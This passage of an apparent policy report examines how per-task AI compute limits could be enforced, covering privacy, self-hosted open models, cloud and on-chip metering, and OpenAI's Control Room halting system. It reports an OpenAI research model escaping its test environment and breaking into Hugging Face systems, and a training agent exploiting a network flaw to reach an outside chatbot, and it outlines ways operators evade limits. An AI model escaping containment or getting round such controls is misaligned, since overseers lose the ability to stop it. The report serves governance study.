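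Privacy rules can also affect which seller a customer chooses. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry had no European data zone for Claude models, and that safeguards could send flagged content to Anthropic for review. A practitioner quoted there said that a large Dutch bank didn't let its staff use Claude through Foundry for this reason. If a compute limit required some companies to retain more data than others, customers concerned about privacy would have a reason to switch, as would those trying to evade the limit.

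### The surveillance objection

Ansari argues that monitoring the computation and content of individual requests would be legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. People use models to draft private letters, ask about illnesses and prepare legal cases. It is unresolved whether European and American privacy law would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce a limit, and Ansari expects the answer to vary between jurisdictions. Political support is also uncertain, because people who favour rules for a few companies' training runs may not accept monitoring of their own questions.

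The automatic misuse scans that providers already run are a weak argument for a legal duty to report to the state, because a business can negotiate its contract or choose another provider, but nobody can opt out of a legal duty. Information collected to enforce a compute limit could also be used later in a tax investigation or to help identify a journalist's source.

A more persuasive reply is to collect less data. Providers could report only totals, and only for sessions above a high threshold on their most capable models, which would leave out nearly all private use. The regulator could request content in a particular case with a court order. Trusted execution environments could in principle let software compare requests without showing them to anyone, but Ansari finds no legal framework that would compel providers to offer this.

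A regulator that received only totals and verified identities could detect a company that openly ran one project through three accounts in its own name. It would miss a group that used several identities and kept each session short, because finding that group would require comparing what its members wrote. Reading everyone's requests would be a serious invasion of privacy for a limit meant to slow down a small number of dangerous projects, especially when the people it targets could move to models that no provider monitors.

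## Self-hosted models and providers' own use

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. No AI company then bills the operator for tokens or can stop a task at a legal limit. There is a related gap at the companies that develop models, because their staff and research programs use computation that no customer pays for.

### What disappears with the provider

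Hosting companies sell access to many open-weight models by the token, and a per-task limit could apply to those companies as it would to OpenAI or Anthropic. Token billing doesn't cover operators who run a model directly, on rented or owned chips.

| | Open model from a hosting company | Open model on rented chips | Open model on owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Host's usage records | Operator's own logs, if any | Operator's own logs, if any |
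| Outside bill | Tokens | Chip-hours | Hardware and electricity |
| Account with an outside company | Yes, with the host | Yes, with the cloud company | None needed to run the model |
| Outsider able to stop a task | Host | Cloud company, by shutting down the machine | None |

The software that runs a model still counts tokens, and a company could use those counts to keep its own staff within a limit. But the operator can edit or delete the logs, and there is no token invoice to compare them with.

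Effort controls also remain, but the operator sets them. The operator can choose the highest level, raise the maximum length as far as the model and the chips' memory allow, and run as many parallel attempts as the hardware can handle. The operator can even prolong the model's reasoning by blocking the token that would end it. An advisory budget is weaker still, since it works only if the model follows it, and the operator can retrain the model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove restraints built into a model's parameters but not controls on someone else's platform. Because a self-hosting operator doesn't use anyone else's platform, no such controls apply.

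### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are close enough behind closed ones that a limit on commercial providers may not cover most of the capabilities that worry regulators. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The margins of error for all three overlap.

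The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. Even so, open models are good enough for serious use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching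 Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

A limit on providers could delay access to a dangerous capability only for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model became dangerous above two million tokens and providers enforced a limit there, an open model with similar abilities might be available without any limit within four to ten months. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses.

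Training thresholds don't fill the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, which took about ten times as much training compute according to an Epoch AI estimate for GPT-5 that it labels speculative.

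The share of all AI use that runs on self-hosted models is much harder to establish. A routing service can count requests to open models hosted by companies, but those requests are already tied to accounts and invoices. A private copy sends no usage reports, and a single download might be used for one afternoon's test or for a year of heavy work. A regulator therefore couldn't tell how much computation fell outside a limit on providers.

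### Hardware and the cost of one long task

Memory decides what hardware a model needs. The approximate requirement is

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter.

The total parameter count matters even for a mixture-of-experts model, because the hardware normally has to hold all the parameters in memory. Operators often compress parameters to half a byte each. At that size, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. The roughly 120 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on one such chip. That model, released in August 2025, scores about 17 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, roughly twice the average gap between the best open and closed models.

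In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pace holds, a capability that a regulator limits at commercial providers today may be available on home computers by the end of 2027.

Most people who need a large model for a short time would rent. Consider again the software project that needed 2.5 million output tokens, and suppose that a large open model runs on a server with eight chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $24 an hour. The cost of each token then depends on how busy the server is:

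cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000.

The speeds in this table are illustrative, and the costs leave out the time the model needs to read its input.

| Agents working at once | Combined tokens per second | Time for 2.5 million tokens | Rent | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 11.6 hours | $278 | $111 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.4 hours | $33 | $13 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 14 minutes | $5.60 | $2.20 |

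A server generates text far more efficiently for many agents at once than for one, because it loads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for every agent. With ten agents, as in the original example, the job would cost about a third of the $100 list price of Claude Fable 5.2's output. With one agent, it would cost nearly three times as much as with Fable 5.2. The operator also needs skilled staff to install and maintain the software, but many companies have them.

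An open model may need more tokens to do equally good work. If it needed 14 times as many, the ratio Ruiloba Portilla found on difficult science questions, the job would take 35 million tokens, far over any two-million-token limit. Ten agents would finish it in about 19 hours for about $470, which an individual could afford.

### High running costs and a few dangerous tasks

Ord expects inference scaling to make open weights somewhat less important. If strong performance depends on heavy computation for every task, a free download saves the user little, because they still have to pay to run the model. Someone who stole the model would face the same running costs. In Ord's scenario, training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. The thief's chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that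 didn't need the extra inference.

This limits what an operator can do at scale. At $470 a job, 10,000 jobs a day would cost $4.7 million a day. A fraud campaign that used long reasoning for each of millions of targets would need a budget and a supply of chips that are hard to hide.

High running costs matter much less in the case that worried Ord, where someone needs only a few answers about a weapon. Cybersecurity now provides some evidence of how much a few dangerous tasks cost. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could have used such an exploit to break into computers still waiting for the update.

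The published fix made the model's task easier by showing where the flaw was. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, and turning advice about a pathogen into a weapon may be too, because it requires laboratory work. But almost any criminal group can afford $1,000, which would buy about 75 million tokens on the ten-agent server above.

Both of Ord's effects can therefore be real, since they concern different users. High running costs restrain someone who wants to run a model millions of times. They do least to restrain someone with a few questions and plenty to spend on each, which is the kind of user a per-task limit targets.

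### Ansari's ratings against self-hosting operators

Ansari rated each of 20 mechanisms for governing inference against "deployers", the people or organisations that run a model, with low, medium and high resources. Nine mechanisms are adequate against a low-resource deployer and two against a medium-resource one. Against a state, the high-resource case, 17 are inadequate and three are partial: secure hardware that attests which model ran, signed tool calls, and rate limiting.

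The rating for rate limiting is hard to justify. Ansari argues that a state running its own models must still go through a platform that applies a quota to reach commercial scale. That is true if the state rents capacity from a foreign cloud company or sells its service through someone else's marketplace, but a state with its own data centre and a downloaded model can reach whatever scale its chips allow without a quota. It may not even need commercial scale if it wants help with only a handful of weapons problems.

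The argument also conflicts with Ansari's other ratings. Ansari rates ten mechanisms, including token accounting and identity checks, as inadequate against a state because it hosts its own models outside the platform. Ansari's stated rule is to choose the harsher rating when in doubt, which would make rate limiting inadequate too and raise the total to 18.

The remaining two partial ratings also depend on the operator wanting something from an outsider. Signatures and attestation are hard to forge, so they are useful when a state has to prove to a treaty partner or customer which model it ran. If nobody can demand proof, the operator can leave them out.

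An operator can escape these controls without a state's resources. Ansari based the ratings on evidence from large commercial providers and treats models on private machines as a limit on their coverage. The nine adequate ratings against a weak deployer therefore don't show that a regulator could control a student running a small open model on a gaming computer. Ansari acknowledges that such use has no shared monitoring and suggests governing the hardware instead. The operator's resources mainly determine how large a model they can run and how many tasks they can give it.

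### Chip-hours and customer checks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an earlier survey of twenty mechanisms, describes how cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic. The companies need this data for billing and fraud detection, so a regulator could use it now. The records cover only each company's own customers, not chips that an operator owns.

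A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and a regulator could convert chip-hours into operations as in the earlier check on providers' token logs. The ten-agent job above would appear on the cloud bill as about 11 chip-hours. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is enough for at most

11.1 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^19 operations.

If the model had 100 billion active parameters, generating the text would take about 5 × 10^17 operations, or just over 1% of the maximum. A cloud company that measured utilisation could correct for the difference.

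Even an exact total of chip-hours wouldn't show what the chips were working on. In the same 11 chip-hours, one agent could generate 300,000 tokens and a hundred agents could generate 15 million. Those 15 million tokens could come from one large task or from thousands of short conversations. The customer could also have used the chips to train a small model. The cloud company can't tell these uses apart without looking inside the customer's machine, which raises the same privacy problems as reading prompts.

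Software can distinguish some kinds of work from outside. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Enforcing a per-task limit would also require a different distinction, between one long inference task and many short ones, and these can look identical from outside.

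Identity checks on people who rent chips would help investigators find out who rented a suspicious server. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, introduced such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Customers can still divide work between companies or countries, as they can with tokens.

A bigger problem is that such rules are meant to catch much larger jobs. The executive order's reporting rule for computing clusters applied above 10^20 operations a second. The eight-chip server peaks at about 8 × 10^15, less than a ten-thousandth of that. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. One eight-chip server running for a 30-day month uses 5,760 chip-hours and can generate about 1.3 billion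 tokens at the ten-agent speed. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every small company that rents such a server full time.

Electricity use is an even coarser measure. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an early open model, used 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An eight-chip server draws around 10 kilowatts, so the ten-agent job would use about 14 kilowatt-hours, too little to notice in a data centre's bill.

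An operator could also avoid renting a whole server. Ansari points to decentralised networks, such as Petals and Bittensor, that split a request among computers owned by different people, sometimes in different countries. Each owner's computer does only part of the computation, so none of the owners has a record of the task.

### Meters built into chips

A meter inside the chip would work wherever the chip was, including in a private data centre. Ansari compares three designs.

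One design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and would disable essential circuits when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, or 0.5%. The blocks would provide redundancy but would be physically exposed across the chip.

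Another design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100 chips, which track operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined operator because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can reach them through the chip's firmware.

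On-chip metering still requires research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest and possibly not until 2034. Older chips without meters would keep working. A scheme for data-centre chips would also not cover the consumer graphics cards that can run smaller models.

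The meter would measure computation more accurately than a cloud bill, but it wouldn't identify tasks either. Generating two million output tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. A chip performing 10^14 operations a second would use up an allowance of that size in 67 minutes, whether it had worked on one task or a thousand. An operator with eight chips would get eight allowances. An authority could instead issue an allowance for each declared project, but it would have to trust the operator to say what belonged to the project, as with the shared task number in the previous section.

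### Developers' internal use

Developers of closed models can also run them without a customer, an invoice or a plan cap. The models they run this way are often more capable than those on sale and may not have finished safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A per-task limit enforced through billing would apply only to external deployment.

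Internal tasks can also be very large. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If each agent generated 100 tokens a second, they would reach two million tokens in two seconds.

Developers must track their own computation to allocate scarce chips, but they disclose little about how much they use. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the research institute gives its projects budgets of chip time, mainly for large training jobs. Chip time is the same kind of measure as a cloud bill and has the same weakness as a basis for per-task limits.

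OpenAI says its expanded safety monitoring, which reads models' reasoning and examines their internal activity, uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. To calculate that ratio, the company must measure at least some of its internal inference. But it didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total from the ratio. A legal limit on compute for internal tasks would have to exclude monitoring, or developers would have a reason to do less of it.

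### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has disclosed more about how it stops internal work. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including jobs that generate training text, test a model or process data. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

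凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the sequence:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job requests text from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If the job has lost its permission, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that the check takes place in the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. For frontier models, all requests fail if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it.

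Unlike the billing system, this system already gives every research job an identifier and lets the company withdraw permission from the whole job at once, however many agents are working on it. To enforce a compute limit, OpenAI would need to keep a running token total for each identifier and issue the halt order when the total reached the limit. Researchers could still evade the limit by dividing a project between several jobs, but the company could discipline them for this because they work for it and use its machines. The limit would have little force if the company itself wanted the project to continue.

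A 35-second delay matters more for larger jobs. Ten agents generating a combined 500 tokens a second would add 17,500 tokens, under 1% of a two-million-token limit, while the 10,000 agents would add 35 million. For jobs of that size, OpenAI would have to reserve tokens in advance or issue the order well before the limit.

People can also take much longer to act than the software. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. In that time, ten agents at the same speed could generate 4.5 million tokens. A numerical limit could avoid this delay, because software can check a total against it without waiting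 for anyone's judgement.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI uses separate systems to shut down models that serve customers. When employees use a model for ordinary work, outside the isolated research environment, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models at that stage, but monitoring for dangerous behaviour is different from limiting computation.

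The law on internal use is also unsettled. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo finding that the EU AI Act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what its duties mean for individual inference jobs. A regulator could estimate a developer's internal use by subtracting the computation done for customers from the total done on its chips. The result would be a single figure covering training, testing and staff use, so the regulator would need the developer's job records to find the largest single task.
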